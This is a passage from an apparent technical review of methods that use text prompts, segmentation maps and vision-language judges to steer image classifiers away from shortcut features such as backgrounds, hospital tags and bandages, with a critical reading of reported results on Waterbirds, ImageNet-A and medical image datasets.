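Petryk and colleagues tested the effect of the text more directly by making the background the thing to classify in the 100% version of Waterbirds. The training pictures and labels stayed the same, but the prompts now named a "nature scene", an "outdoor scene" or a "landscape". GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 7.32 points from a standard network's 72.90%, and per-group accuracy by 2.22 points from 86.75%.

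Besides changing the text from the bird experiment, Petryk and colleagues relabelled the validation pictures by background, combined the maps by taking the highest value at each pixel instead of the average, and used a λ of 1,000 instead of 10,000. A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of the text from that of the validation labels. On a picture where bird and background conflict, such as a waterbird on land, every answer follows one or the other. If a network gets all the other pictures right, its per-group accuracy shows how often it follows the bird and how often it follows the background.

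| Training | Validation labels | Conflicting pictures where the answer follows the bird | Conflicting pictures where the answer follows the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Bird | 40% | 60% |
| GALS, bird prompts | Bird | 59% | 41% |
| Standard | Background | 27% | 73% |
| GALS, landscape prompts | Background | 22% | 78% |

Any errors on the other pictures would mean that the networks follow the feature in the validation labels somewhat more often than the table shows. The two standard networks had the same training data and no text but differ by 13 points, presumably because the validation labels influenced which trained network the researchers kept. The landscape prompts added only 4 or 5 points to an existing preference for the background.

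The bird prompts provide the stronger evidence because they worked against that preference and still switched the classifier from the background to the bird on about 19% of the conflicting pictures. Together, the experiments suggest that text can shift training towards either of two rules that fit the labels equally well. They do not test whether text can counteract labels that favour the shortcut, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. Even with the bird prompts, the classifier still followed the background on up to four in ten conflicting pictures.

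### The same word with a different training method

Liu and colleagues got much better results on Waterbirds with almost the same text, "a bird". Their method, SupER, splits the network's representation of a picture into two parts and attaches a classifier to each. Training pushes the Grad-CAM map of one, the bird classifier, towards CLIP's map for "a bird", and the other's towards the reverse of that map. Another term in the loss encourages the components of the representation to vary independently, and a penalty on large weights encourages the bird classifier to use many features of the bird instead of a few. Only the bird classifier makes the final prediction.

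On the 100% version, SupER's worst-group accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 55.0% for GALS in the same experiments. A network that Liu and colleagues trained and tested on birds without any background reached 83.0%, so the word "bird" is specific enough for a classifier to come close to the accuracy possible without backgrounds. SupER and GALS take their maps from the same type of CLIP model, so the gap between them probably comes mainly from how training uses the map. All the methods compared had some help from group labels, because Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest.

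The choice of word still made a large difference. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered SupER's worst-group accuracy by 29.2 points on the 95% version and 44.8 points on the 100% version. On six sets of dog pictures, replacing "dog" with "animal" led to an average drop of 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to a looser match between the broader word and the visual features. But the bird is normally the only animal in a Waterbirds picture, so a person would outline the same pixels for either word. This suggests that "animal" specified the right region and CLIP located it badly.

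### Text as a target for features

Text can also enter training without pointing to any region. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, write a description of each class and use a frozen language model to turn it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The image classifier also represents each picture as a vector, whose entries are its features. Training penalises the classifier when similarities between pictures differ from similarities between the descriptions of their classes:

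$$
L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2
$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures in a batch. The table $S_v$ contains the similarity between the feature vectors of each pair of pictures, and $S_l$ contains the similarity between their descriptions.

With only two classes, every value in $S_l$ is either 1, for two pictures of the same class, or *s*, the similarity of the two descriptions, for two pictures of different classes. However detailed the descriptions are, they affect the classifier only through *s*. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, a network could reduce the penalty to zero while ignoring the birds, by giving every water background one vector and every land background another, with similarity *s* between them. This kind of guidance therefore can't steer a network towards the bird over the background, as a map can.

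The gains on Waterbirds were small. In Gowda and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2%. On a set of face photographs where hair colour was a shortcut for gender, overall accuracy rose more, from 61.3% to 72.1%. But it still reached 68.9%, about 70% of that gain, when the researchers deliberately gave the classes the wrong descriptions.

Gowda and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the descriptions drives the gains. Their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, support this better than their results on faces. The right descriptions raised accuracy slightly, from 94.8% to 95.1%, and the wrong ones lowered it to 93.1%. With two genders, simply swapping the descriptions would leave *s* unchanged. Most of the gain on faces may come from the pressure to give pictures of the same class similar features, which any pair of descriptions would create.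 Another variant in the study uses no class descriptions. It passes the picture's features through a frozen part of a language model and reached 75.9% on the faces.

### Features that share the same pixels

A guidance map can separate a bird from a lake because they occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that GALS does not work when the relevant feature and the shortcut overlap. Their example is predicting a person's age from pictures in which age is confounded with race. Wrinkles and skin colour are both on the face, so a map that highlights the face lets the classifier use either. A sentence such as "judge age by wrinkles, not by skin colour" can easily express the distinction, but converting the sentence into a map would lose it.

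Yang and colleagues had to work around this limit on ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in the training set and the colours are reversed in the test set. A map for "digit" covers the coloured strokes, so to favour shape over colour, they widened the map slightly and kept only a thin band along the digit's edge. Accuracy reached 64.9%, compared with 0.1% for both standard training and the 2017 gradient penalty. The useful information about shape came from this extra step, which they chose because they knew that colour was the shortcut. The band still contains coloured pixels, which may help explain why accuracy stayed far below the 96.2% on Decoy MNIST.

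Liu and colleagues combined SupER with JTT on another set of coloured digits. JTT trains a network briefly and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 84.4% with the combination and 83.3% with JTT alone, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. JTT depends on training examples that contradict the colour rule, and these made up 0.5% of this dataset. If there were none, neither the errors nor a map of the digit would show that colour was the wrong feature.

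## Turning text into image regions

SupER lost accuracy when "animal" replaced "bird", which suggests that a lot can depend on the step that turns a phrase into a guidance map. GALS and SupER use CLIP for this step. Later methods refine CLIP's map with a second vision model, or use a detector and a segmenter instead.

### From a phrase to a 7-by-7 map

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. Training moved the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To score a picture $x$ against a phrase $t$, software computes the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector $u(x)$ and the phrase's vector $v(t)$:

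$$
s(x,t)=\frac{u(x)\cdot v(t)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(t)\rVert}
$$

This gives one number for the whole picture, with no information about where the bird is. Grad-CAM adds the location. In GALS, CLIP's picture encoder is a convolutional network whose last block outputs a stack of grids $A^k$, each with 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM computes how fast the score changes with each cell, averages these rates over the $Z = 49$ cells of a grid to get that grid's weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

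$$
\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s(x,t)}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad
G_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)
$$

Suppose only two grids matter for the phrase "a photo of a bird". One responds to feathers and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to ripples on water and has a weight of −0.1. A cell on the bird, with activations of 4 and 1, scores 1.9. A cell on the lake, with activations of 0 and 5, scores −0.5, which the formula raises to zero.

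Now suppose that CLIP has learned from its captions to associate birds with water, so the ripples have a weight of 0.2. The bird cell gets 2.2 and the lake cell 1.0. Dividing by the largest value gives the lake a guidance value of 0.45, so GALS penalises gradients there at only 55% of the full rate. Grad-CAM's map is still accurate, because the water does raise CLIP's score. A good guidance map therefore requires both a faithful explanation of CLIP and that CLIP recognise the bird from the bird itself.

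The map is coarse. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, so the cells along the bird's edge also contain background. Enlarging the map smooths it without adding detail. Petryk and colleagues found that, in rare cases, a prompt gave a map of zeros. Such a map would make GALS penalise gradients over the whole picture, including the bird, so they used the map from the other prompt.

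### Completing the map with a second vision model

Some ways to improve these maps come from research on weakly supervised segmentation, which trains models to outline objects using only labels that list what each picture contains. *Frozen CLIP* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced WeCLIP, which uses CLIP unchanged to make rough outlines. A small decoder learns from these outlines while a refinement module corrects them.

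The successor, WeCLIP+, also uses features from DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions. Researchers score such outlines by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. *Frozen CLIP-DINO* (2025) reports a mean score of 83.9% for WeCLIP+ on the VOC 2012 dataset and 56.3% on COCO, which has more categories and more crowded scenes.

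Yang uses WeCLIP+ to make the guidance maps for R4RR:

1. Someone lists foreground terms, such as "bird", and background terms, such as words for shorelines and vegetation.
2. Software inserts each term into the phrase "a clean origami of …". The wording is odd, but earlier work on segmentation with CLIP had selected it because it gave better outlines.
3. CLIP and Grad-CAM produce a rough map.
4. The refinement module combines CLIP and DINO features of small patches and uses CLIP's attention to extend the rough map over the rest of the object.
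5. After a short training run on the task's own pictures, which changes only the refinement module, the software stores one map per picture.

R4RR then shrinks the detailed map to the classifier's coarse grid. This largely removes the sharper edges, so any advantage over CLIP's plain map must come mostly from covering the right cells.

Adding a second model can make the map worse. *DiCLIP* (2026) combines CLIP with attention maps from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Adding these maps without first refining them lowered the mean intersection over union from 77.1% to 75.1%.

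Yang tested each map source by training classifiers with it, under both the GALS penalty and R4RR's procedure, which constrains the classifier's class activation map. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. A standard network reached 40.3% on the 100% version of Waterbirds and 48.0% on Red Meat.

| Source of the map | Waterbirds, GALS penalty | Waterbirds, R4RR training | Red Meat, GALS penalty | Red Meat, R4RR training |
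|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional encoder | 38.1 | 76.2 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| CLIP, transformer encoder | 57.2 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| WeCLIP+ | 40.9 | 84.8 | 57.4 | 60.9 |

The WeCLIP+ maps were 8.6 points better than the next best source on both datasets when used with R4RR's training, but the same maps left the Waterbirds classifier no better than a standard network when used with the GALS penalty. Classifier accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of a guidance map's quality, because it also depends on how training uses the map. The maps could be checked directly against hand-drawn outlines, which exist for Waterbirds.

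Yang also replaced parts of WeCLIP+ and concluded that R4RR is largely insensitive to which parts are used. The results support this more for birds and digits than for Red Meat. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.8% to 81.6% on Waterbirds and from 60.9% to 53.3% on Red Meat. Replacing DINO with a variant, XCiT-DINO, made little difference on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy on Red Meat to 54.1%.

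### From a phrase to a box to an outline

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that Grounding DINO finds what a free-form phrase refers to and returns a box around it. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes a box or a click and outlines whatever object lies there, without naming its category. Grounded-SAM combines the two into an open-vocabulary segmenter. SAM doesn't check the phrase, so if Grounding DINO boxes the wrong object, SAM still outlines it precisely.

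*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) combines both steps in one model. The model takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every instance in the picture. One part estimates the probability that the concept is present at all. Another estimates, for each candidate region, the probability that the region matches the phrase if the concept is present. The region's final score is the product of the two. The two parts are separate because recognising a concept benefits from the whole scene, whereas outlining it depends on local detail.

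Their benchmark tests both abilities on free-text phrases, many of which name things that are not in the picture. Its main score is

$$
\text{cgF}_1 = 100\times \text{pmF}_1\times \text{IL\_MCC}.
$$

The factor pmF₁ measures the quality of the outlines on pictures that contain the concept, and both missed and false outlines lower it. IL_MCC is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers about whether the concept is present and the correct answers. It is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. A model that outlines buses perfectly but finds a bus in every picture would score close to zero. The table also gives average precision, a standard score for boxes, on COCO's everyday categories.

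| System | Free-text phrases (cgF₁) | COCO boxes (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 72.8 | – |
| SAM 3 | 54.1 | 56.4 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on a related dataset | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | – |
| Grounding DINO (small version) with SAM | 3.3 | 45.7 |

The combination of Grounding DINO and SAM is far behind on free-text phrases but much closer on everyday objects. This is probably because it often detects things that are not there. Carion and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied SAM 3's training data. Without hard negatives, which are plausible phrases for things absent from the picture, the presence score was 0.44. With 30 per picture, it rose to 0.68, while the outline score hardly changed (62.4 and 62.8 on a scale of 100).

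This weakness matters less when the phrase names the whole object, because the class label guarantees that a picture in the bird dataset contains a bird. It matters more for parts such as the beak, which can be hidden or out of frame. In those cases, a segmenter that always returns something will outline the wrong region.

SAM 3 scores well below human annotators, but checking its output closed about half of the gap. Carion and colleagues raised the score to 62.3 by adding language models fine-tuned to judge whether the masks were correct and complete. Giving SAM 3 up to three example boxes in a picture raised its score by 21.6 points over text alone, but this requires manual work on each picture, which text was supposed to avoid.

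Later work has gone in other directions. Meta's *SAM 3.1*, released in March 2026, makes it faster to track several objects through a video. *LLMSeg* (2026) uses a general multimodal language model to outline what a text prompt names, without segmentation training.

### Characteristic errors

The simplest error is a missing region. Elisha and colleagues report that Grounded-SAM finds fewer of the parts that occupy less than 2% of the picture, such as the beak of a distant bird. Depending on the penalty, a map that omits the beak can lead training to discourage the classifier from using it, even though the beak may be what separates two species. Petryk and colleagues show examples from Waterbirds and Red Meat in which CLIP's map misses the object and the trained classifier does not ignore the distractors.

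Phrases that describe relations are harder to match to an image region than names. Petryk and colleagues give the example "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table", which requires a model to connect the shirt to the right person and that person to the table. SAM 3 avoids the problem by accepting only a noun with optional modifiers. For longer requests, Carion and colleagues let a multimodal language model choose simple phrases, inspect the masks that SAM 3 returns and try again. On ReasonSeg, a benchmark of requests that require reasoning, the best such combination scored 74.0, compared with 61.3 for the best earlier system.

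Negation doesn't fit these interfaces well either. "Everything except the water" is not a simple noun phrase, and a CLIP prompt such as "a photo without water" still contains the word "water". GALS, R4RR and SupER therefore use only affirmative phrases and build the exclusion into the training. To exclude the water, a user has to name it and then tell the software to use the resulting map in reverse.

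Some words don't correspond to any image region. When Elisha and colleagues asked a language model for typical features of a lion, the list might include "aggressive behaviour", for which Grounded-SAM returns an empty mask. Carion and colleagues list other problem cases: "mouse" has two meanings, "cozy" is a matter of opinion, and annotators can disagree about whether "mirror" includes the frame. For the main part of their benchmark, they collected three annotations per phrase and scored against the best match, so their scores allow for some disagreement.

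Specialised vocabulary is also a problem. On RF100-VL, a collection of detection tasks that includes specialised domains, SAM 3 scored only 15.2 without task-specific training, slightly below Grounding DINO's 15.7. Its score rose to 36.5 when it was given ten examples to learn from. Elisha and colleagues expect problems earlier in the process too, because a general language model's list of concepts for medical or satellite images may be imprecise or incomplete. They recommend a specialised language model or a list written by experts. Text is therefore a less dependable source of maps for medical images, where shortcuts such as hospital markers do harm, than for photographs of birds.

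The guide can also share the classifier's shortcut. When Yang had CLIP sort the Waterbirds test pictures into landbirds and waterbirds, CLIP's map peaked on the bird in only 32% of them. This suggests that "a photo of a waterbird" is a risky prompt for that class. A prompt that names only "bird" may give better maps, because habitat is a weaker clue to whether a picture contains a bird at all. R4RR lost little accuracy when Yang blurred or inverted a random 15% of its maps, but if most waterbird maps highlighted water, they would consistently push the classifier toward relying on the background.

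Better segmentation would not solve the problem of sauce on the ribs in Red Meat, because an outline that closely follows the food's visible surface will include the sauce.

### CFT: outlining parts instead of whole objects

Elisha and colleagues argue that an outline of the whole object is too coarse, because it treats the beak and the belly as equally important. Their method, CFT (Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning), adapts a network already trained on ImageNet:

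1. GPT-4o-mini proposes concepts for each class.
2. Grounded-SAM looks for them in sample pictures, and the software drops the rare ones.
3. For each training picture, the software merges the outlines of the remaining concepts into one mask.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the network so that its relevance map, which comes from a form of relevance propagation called AttnLRP, agrees with the mask.

For 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this left 1,852 concepts, or fewer than four per class. They covered roughly 35% of the relevant region. Checking how much of the object they cover removed nothing further. Fine-tuning used three pictures from each of these classes, 1,500 in all.

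Write $S$ for the set of patches inside the mask, $\bar S$ for those outside, and $\Phi_p$ for the relevance of patch $p$, between 0 and 1. The loss is

$$
L = 0.8\,\Big[\,0.5\,\underbrace{\Big(-\tfrac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log \Phi_p\Big)}_{\text{reward inside}} + 1.2\,\underbrace{\Big(-\tfrac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)\Big)}_{\text{penalty outside}}\Big] + 0.2\,L_{\text{cls}}
$$

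A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 contributes 2.30 to the sum for the outside, and one with a relevance of 0.1 contributes 0.105. The inside term penalizes low relevance instead, so unlike GALS, CFT also rewards the network for highlighting the right region. The last term, $L_{\text{cls}}$, is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the class that the network itself predicts. Elisha and colleagues added it because, without such a term, accuracy dropped severely even though the maps closely resembled the masks.

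The main test is ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because standard ImageNet models misclassify them. Averaged over four networks, accuracy rose by 7.31 points for the classes used in fine-tuning and by 7.98 points for the other 500. On ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds, viewpoints and the position of objects, the gains for the same two groups were 6.06 and 6.49 points. On sketches, the gain was 2.38 points for the classes used and 0.83 for the others. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed.

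CFT had no masks for the unseen classes, so the gains on them show that it taught the network more than a list of parts. The network may have learned to give less weight to backgrounds in general. If so, fine-tuning with outlines of whole objects should work nearly as well as fine-tuning with concept masks. On ImageNet-A, human-drawn outlines achieved about four fifths of the gain from concept masks. The vision transformer ViT-B scored 16.09% before fine-tuning, 24.12% after fine-tuning with the outlines and 26.05% with concept masks.

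The remaining 1.93-point lead of concept masks over whole-object masks is hard to interpret because it is smaller than the variation between runs. The same network with the full CFT method scored 24.11% in the comparison of loss terms and 27.76% in the main results. Concept masks have a slightly clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the network scored 82.57% with concept masks and 80.25% with whole-object masks, the latter below the original network's 81.53%.

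Elisha and colleagues also replaced the human outlines with masks that Grounded-SAM produced from the class name, and reported nearly identical results. For the common objects in ImageNet, locating the whole object from text therefore seems accurate enough for this kind of training.

Removing one term of the loss at a time indicates which part of the guidance matters. The table gives ViT-B's accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-R contains artworks, cartoons and other renditions.

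| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.53 | 16.09 | 33.81 | 35.12 |
| Full CFT | 82.57 | 24.11 | 36.34 | 42.29 |
| Without the reward inside | 81.26 | 24.10 | 34.37 | 42.14 |
| Without the penalty outside | 82.50 | 19.14 | 35.13 | 41.70 |
| Without the classification term | 79.82 | 17.96 | 34.29 | 39.65 |
| True labels in the classification term | 82.61 | 21.35 | 34.56 | 41.55 |

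On ImageNet-A, removing the reward for relevance inside the concepts made no difference, whereas removing the penalty for relevance outside them lowered accuracy by about five points. The network improved on these photographs because it was trained to ignore regions outside the concepts. This fits the gains on unseen classes and weakens the claim that the improvement comes from reasoning with concepts such as beaks and wings. But without the reward, most of the gain on ImageNet-R disappeared and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 1.3 points. On ObjectNet, either term alone produced nearly the whole gain.

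The concepts cover only about a third of the relevant region, so the penalty outside them also applies to much of the object. Yet after CFT, the mean intersection over union between ViT-B's maps and outlines of the whole object rose from 62.9% to 68.2%. The network apparently did not follow the boundaries of the parts closely. The ablations do not include a run with masks taken from other pictures, which would help show how much the masks' position matters.

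Filtering the concepts had a modest effect. ViT-B scored 27.92% on ImageNet-A with the standard filter and 26.01% with none. A stricter filter, which kept 694 concepts, gave 24.59%, and a looser one, which kept 2,435, gave 25.13%. The looser filter oddly did worse than no filter, another sign that differences of one or two points in these experiments may not mean much. Replacing AttnLRP with Grad-CAM lowered accuracy by about two points on ImageNet-A and five on ImageNet-R.

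### Learning the mask from the task

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, object to using ready-made segmenters as guides because these models were not built for the classifier's task. In one example, the segmentation of a picture of dogs mainly covers the surroundings. They asked four volunteers to compare SAM's masks with their own system's, and found that SAM's masks could be irrelevant, fragmented or nearly empty.

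Their alternative, ALIGN, trains a small network, the masker, alongside the classifier. For a picture $x$ with the correct class $y$, the masker outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the picture by this mask $M$ keeps one part of it, and multiplying by $1-M$ keeps the rest. With $f_y$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the masker minimises

$$
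\big(f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))-1\big)^2+10\,\lVert M\rVert_1+L_{\text{smooth}}.
$$

The first term is smallest when the classifier gives the right class full probability from the kept part of the image and zero probability from the rest. The second term keeps the mask small, and the third discourages abrupt changes in the mask between neighbouring pixels. After a warm-up without masks, each training step updates the masker and then trains the classifier to match its Grad-CAM map to the new mask.

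Hong and colleagues compared sources of masks on eight sets of photographs, four from a collection of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on photographs from the set it was trained on.

| Mask used in training | Mean accuracy over the eight sets | Sets where it beat training without a mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | – |
| SAM | 82.1% | 2 |
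| The picture's own brightness | 82.4% | 4 |
| Learned by ALIGN | 84.2% | 6 |

They write that external masks improved performance, but SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than no mask on six of the eight sets. The masks also did worse on average than a mask based only on the picture's brightness. This supports the objection that a poor guide can be worse than none. It is weaker evidence against guides that start from a phrase, because SAM by itself has no information about which object the task concerns.

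Hong and colleagues also prove that a mask that leaves out relevant features raises the lowest error any classifier can reach on data like the training data. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, however, CFT did better with partial masks than with whole outlines. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns the best possible classifier that sees only the kept features. CFT's network still sees the whole picture, and its penalty only discourages it from using the rest.

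ALIGN's masks are task-specific only in that they mark what predicts the label. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, the water predicts the label perfectly. A classifier that had learned to rely on the background would predict "waterbird" with high confidence from the water alone and lose that confidence without it, so a mask marking the water would satisfy the first term of the masker's loss. Training would then reinforce the shortcut. The masker receives no text, and nothing else in its loss favours the bird.

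ALIGN can still help when the shortcut is less complete. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on one of the four everyday collections and tested them on each of the others. ALIGN beat standard training in eight of the twelve combinations. Its largest gain was 6.6 points, when classifiers were trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101. Its largest loss was 7.6 points, when they were trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101.

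## Letting a vision-language model judge the classifier's explanations

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, by Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, presents LVLM-VA. Like ALIGN, this method starts from the regions the classifier uses. It then uses a large vision-language model to check whether a written description of the class permits each region. GALS, R4RR and CFT instead turn the text into a map before examining the classifier.

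Reversing the order makes the language model's job easier, because the regions are already outlined and it only has to answer yes or no for each. The description can also be ordinary prose. The one for malignant skin lesions mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several colours, which a segmenter couldn't outline because they are properties, not objects. But each answer applies to a whole region, so training still can't teach the classifier to use a lesion's border and ignore its colour.

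### One radiograph from start to finish

One test task is to tell healthy knees from knees with moderate osteoarthritis. The researchers added a hospital tag, the letter L or R, near the edge of 50% of the healthy training images and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way. One example is a radiograph of a healthy knee with a tag in the bottom left corner.

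LVLM-VA first selects the 256 of the 1,000 training images on which the network is most confident (those with the lowest output entropy). The reasoning is that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended features, so a network tends to be most confident on images where it can use one. Among the knee images, 56% of those selected had a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection and 2% of those on which the network was least confident. The example is therefore likely to be selected.

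The next step is an attribution map based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied to explaining models in general. Imagine revealing the pixels to the network one at a time and noting how much each one changes the expected output. A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has far too many orders to try, so LVLM-VA uses an approximation called DeepLIFT-SHAP, which compares the image with 25 random training images. The values $\Phi_i$ satisfy

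$$
\sum_i \Phi_i(x) = b(x) - \mathbb{E}[b(X)],
$$

where $b(x)$ is the network's raw score for the class and $\mathbb{E}[b(X)]$ is its average score. Suppose the average score for "healthy" is 0.5 and this radiograph scores 3.5. The pixels then share a difference of 3. The tag might get 1.8, the joint 1.7 and everything else −0.5. LVLM-VA discards the negative values and scales the rest to add up to 1, which gives the tag 51% of the positive attribution.

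A Gaussian mixture then divides the map into regions. It places *J* elliptical blobs on the image so that they cover the positive attribution as well as possible, by maximising

$$
\sum_i p_i \log\big(\pi_1\, g_1(z_i) + \dots + \pi_J\, g_J(z_i)\big).
$$

Here $p_i$ is the scaled attribution of pixel *i* and $z_i$ is its position. The function $g_j$ is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on blob *j*, and $\pi_j$ is the blob's share of the attribution. Each pixel joins the blob that most probably accounts for it. The clustering uses only positions and attributions, not what the image shows, so a tag far from the joint tends to get its own cluster. The medical experiments use seven clusters.

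A model called the Critic, in this case GPT-4o, receives the radiograph, the coloured cluster map, an overlay of the two, the correct label and a description of that class. For a healthy knee, the description mentions normal joint spacing and smooth joint surfaces. The Critic describes what each cluster covers and whether this supports the label. For the bottom left cluster, it should report a tag. The Judge, also GPT-4o, uses a few worked examples to reduce this text to a yes or no for each cluster. Its instructions are to reject a cluster that contains both a tag and part of the knee, unless the part of the knee is large.

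The rejected clusters form the mask for Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, and the network then trains further with this penalty. Each batch mixes eight of the selected images with 64 ordinary training images so that the network does not forget what it has learned about knees.

### What the written descriptions contribute

The Critic's prompt mentions hospital tags, although the class descriptions don't. According to the supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, the prompt for knees states that the letters R and L are spurious and usually lie near the edge. The prompts for the other two datasets also name the shortcuts planted in them. The experiments therefore don't show that a vision-language model can catch a shortcut no one has told it about. The person writing the prompt had to know about the bias already, as with the list of background words in *Learning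 to Look*.

The medical content of the descriptions probably made little difference for the knee images. Koebler and colleagues explain that the model could not judge which parts of a knee are relevant, so it rejected only clusters that contained a tag. An instruction to ignore the letters might have produced the same masks.

For skin lesions, the Judge checks whether each cluster covers the lesion, and the mask includes every cluster that does not. The result is close to what a segmenter would produce from the word "lesion". It also covers shadows and reflections that no one listed. Running the method without the class descriptions would measure what they add. As another limit, Koebler and colleagues note that experts often recognise a condition intuitively and may find it hard to put into words.

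### Results on digits, knees and skin

On Decoy MNIST, the method selected 256 of 48,000 training pictures and divided each map into three clusters. Test accuracy and the share of attribution outside the grey patch rose as λ increased to 100,000, where they came close to the results with exact masks. Beyond that, accuracy collapsed, as it had with very large values of λ in the 2017 experiments. A small selection can be enough for such a simple shortcut. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) found that the same penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the patches.

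The medical experiments used a λ of 1, the lowest value in the range Koebler and colleagues searched, so a setting that works on one task may be useless on another. The medical experiments also used no weight decay, although Ghitu and colleagues argue that the penalty needs a lot of it.

The skin-lesion training set had 1,800 benign and 1,800 malignant images. Half the benign images showed a coloured bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones did. In both the knee and skin test sets, the shortcut was equally common in each class. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over seven runs for the corrected networks.

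| Method | Knees, average of groups | Knees, worst group | Skin, average of groups | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 58.8 | 3.0 | 74.0 | 23.0 |
| LVLM-VA | 59.5 | 19.1 | 74.9 | 44.6 |
| Group subsampling | 48.7 | 34.6 | 63.8 | 50.9 |
| JTT | 56.9 | 4.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 57.1 | 2.6 | 68.7 | 17.7 |

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data. Group subsampling discards training images until every combination of class and shortcut is equally common. Only ten malignant images show bandages, so subsampling leaves about 40 of the 3,600 skin images, which explains the loss of average accuracy. Subsampling also requires someone to record which images contain the shortcut, whereas LVLM-VA needs only the prompt.

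LVLM-VA was the only method that raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering the average. Subsampling had higher worst-group accuracy on both, but its average accuracy on the knee dataset was slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

After LVLM-VA's correction, the knee network still called about four out of five arthritic knees with a tag healthy. A coin toss would get half of this group, the worst one, right. The 16-point gain is real, but the network was weak to begin with and its errors still follow the shortcut. The skin result is more useful because the classifier was better and the gain was larger, at about 22 points.

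The skin classifier also became somewhat more robust to image changes unrelated to bandages. Altering the contrast of the test images reduced its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points less than before, and blurring them reduced it by 2.2 points less. Koebler and colleagues attribute this to the network's focus on relevant features, but a network that responds less strongly to its input in general could show the same improvement.

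### How much depends on the verdicts and the clusters

Better vision-language models gave better verdicts on the knee images, and worst-group accuracy rose with them.

| Critic and Judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 20 points |

With GPT-5, worst-group accuracy was still only about 23%. If GPT-5's verdicts were as good as its verdict accuracy suggests, most of the remaining problem lies in the attribution map, the penalty or the training, and a stronger judge would not fix it. But that score is ambiguous, because the main paper defines verdict accuracy as whether a rejected cluster really contains part of a tag, while the supplement defines it as the share of tag-overlapping clusters that the models reject. Under the supplement's definition, a judge that rejected every cluster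 would also score 1.00.

GPT-4o-mini's gain of nine points shows that even poor verdicts can help. This fits an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues on Decoy MNIST, in which masks that covered only part of the grey patch raised accuracy by 19.6 points, almost as much as complete masks (19.9 points). Arbitrary masks raised it by only 3.3 points, so a mask can be incomplete but has to be in roughly the right place.

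A comparison with SAM, which divides a radiograph into regions without using the classifier's attribution map, tests the reversal of order more directly. Worst-group accuracy rose by 11 points with SAM's regions and by 16 with the clusters. Koebler and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to SAM often putting the tag and the knee into one segment. But SAM's regions still achieved about two thirds of the gain, and the five-point difference is no larger than the spread between runs. Looking first at what the classifier uses may help, but on this evidence most of the benefit comes from having a model reject regions that contain a tag.

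The user study had 18 participants with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging. Their choices of irrelevant clusters matched the model's in 88% of cases, which supports the model's verdicts. They judged the Critic's reasoning correct in 87% of cases and said the classifier's maps fitted their expectations better after training in 86%. This last figure measures plausibility, so it can't show that the classifier changed its decision rule. The participants were also not the medical experts the method is meant for.

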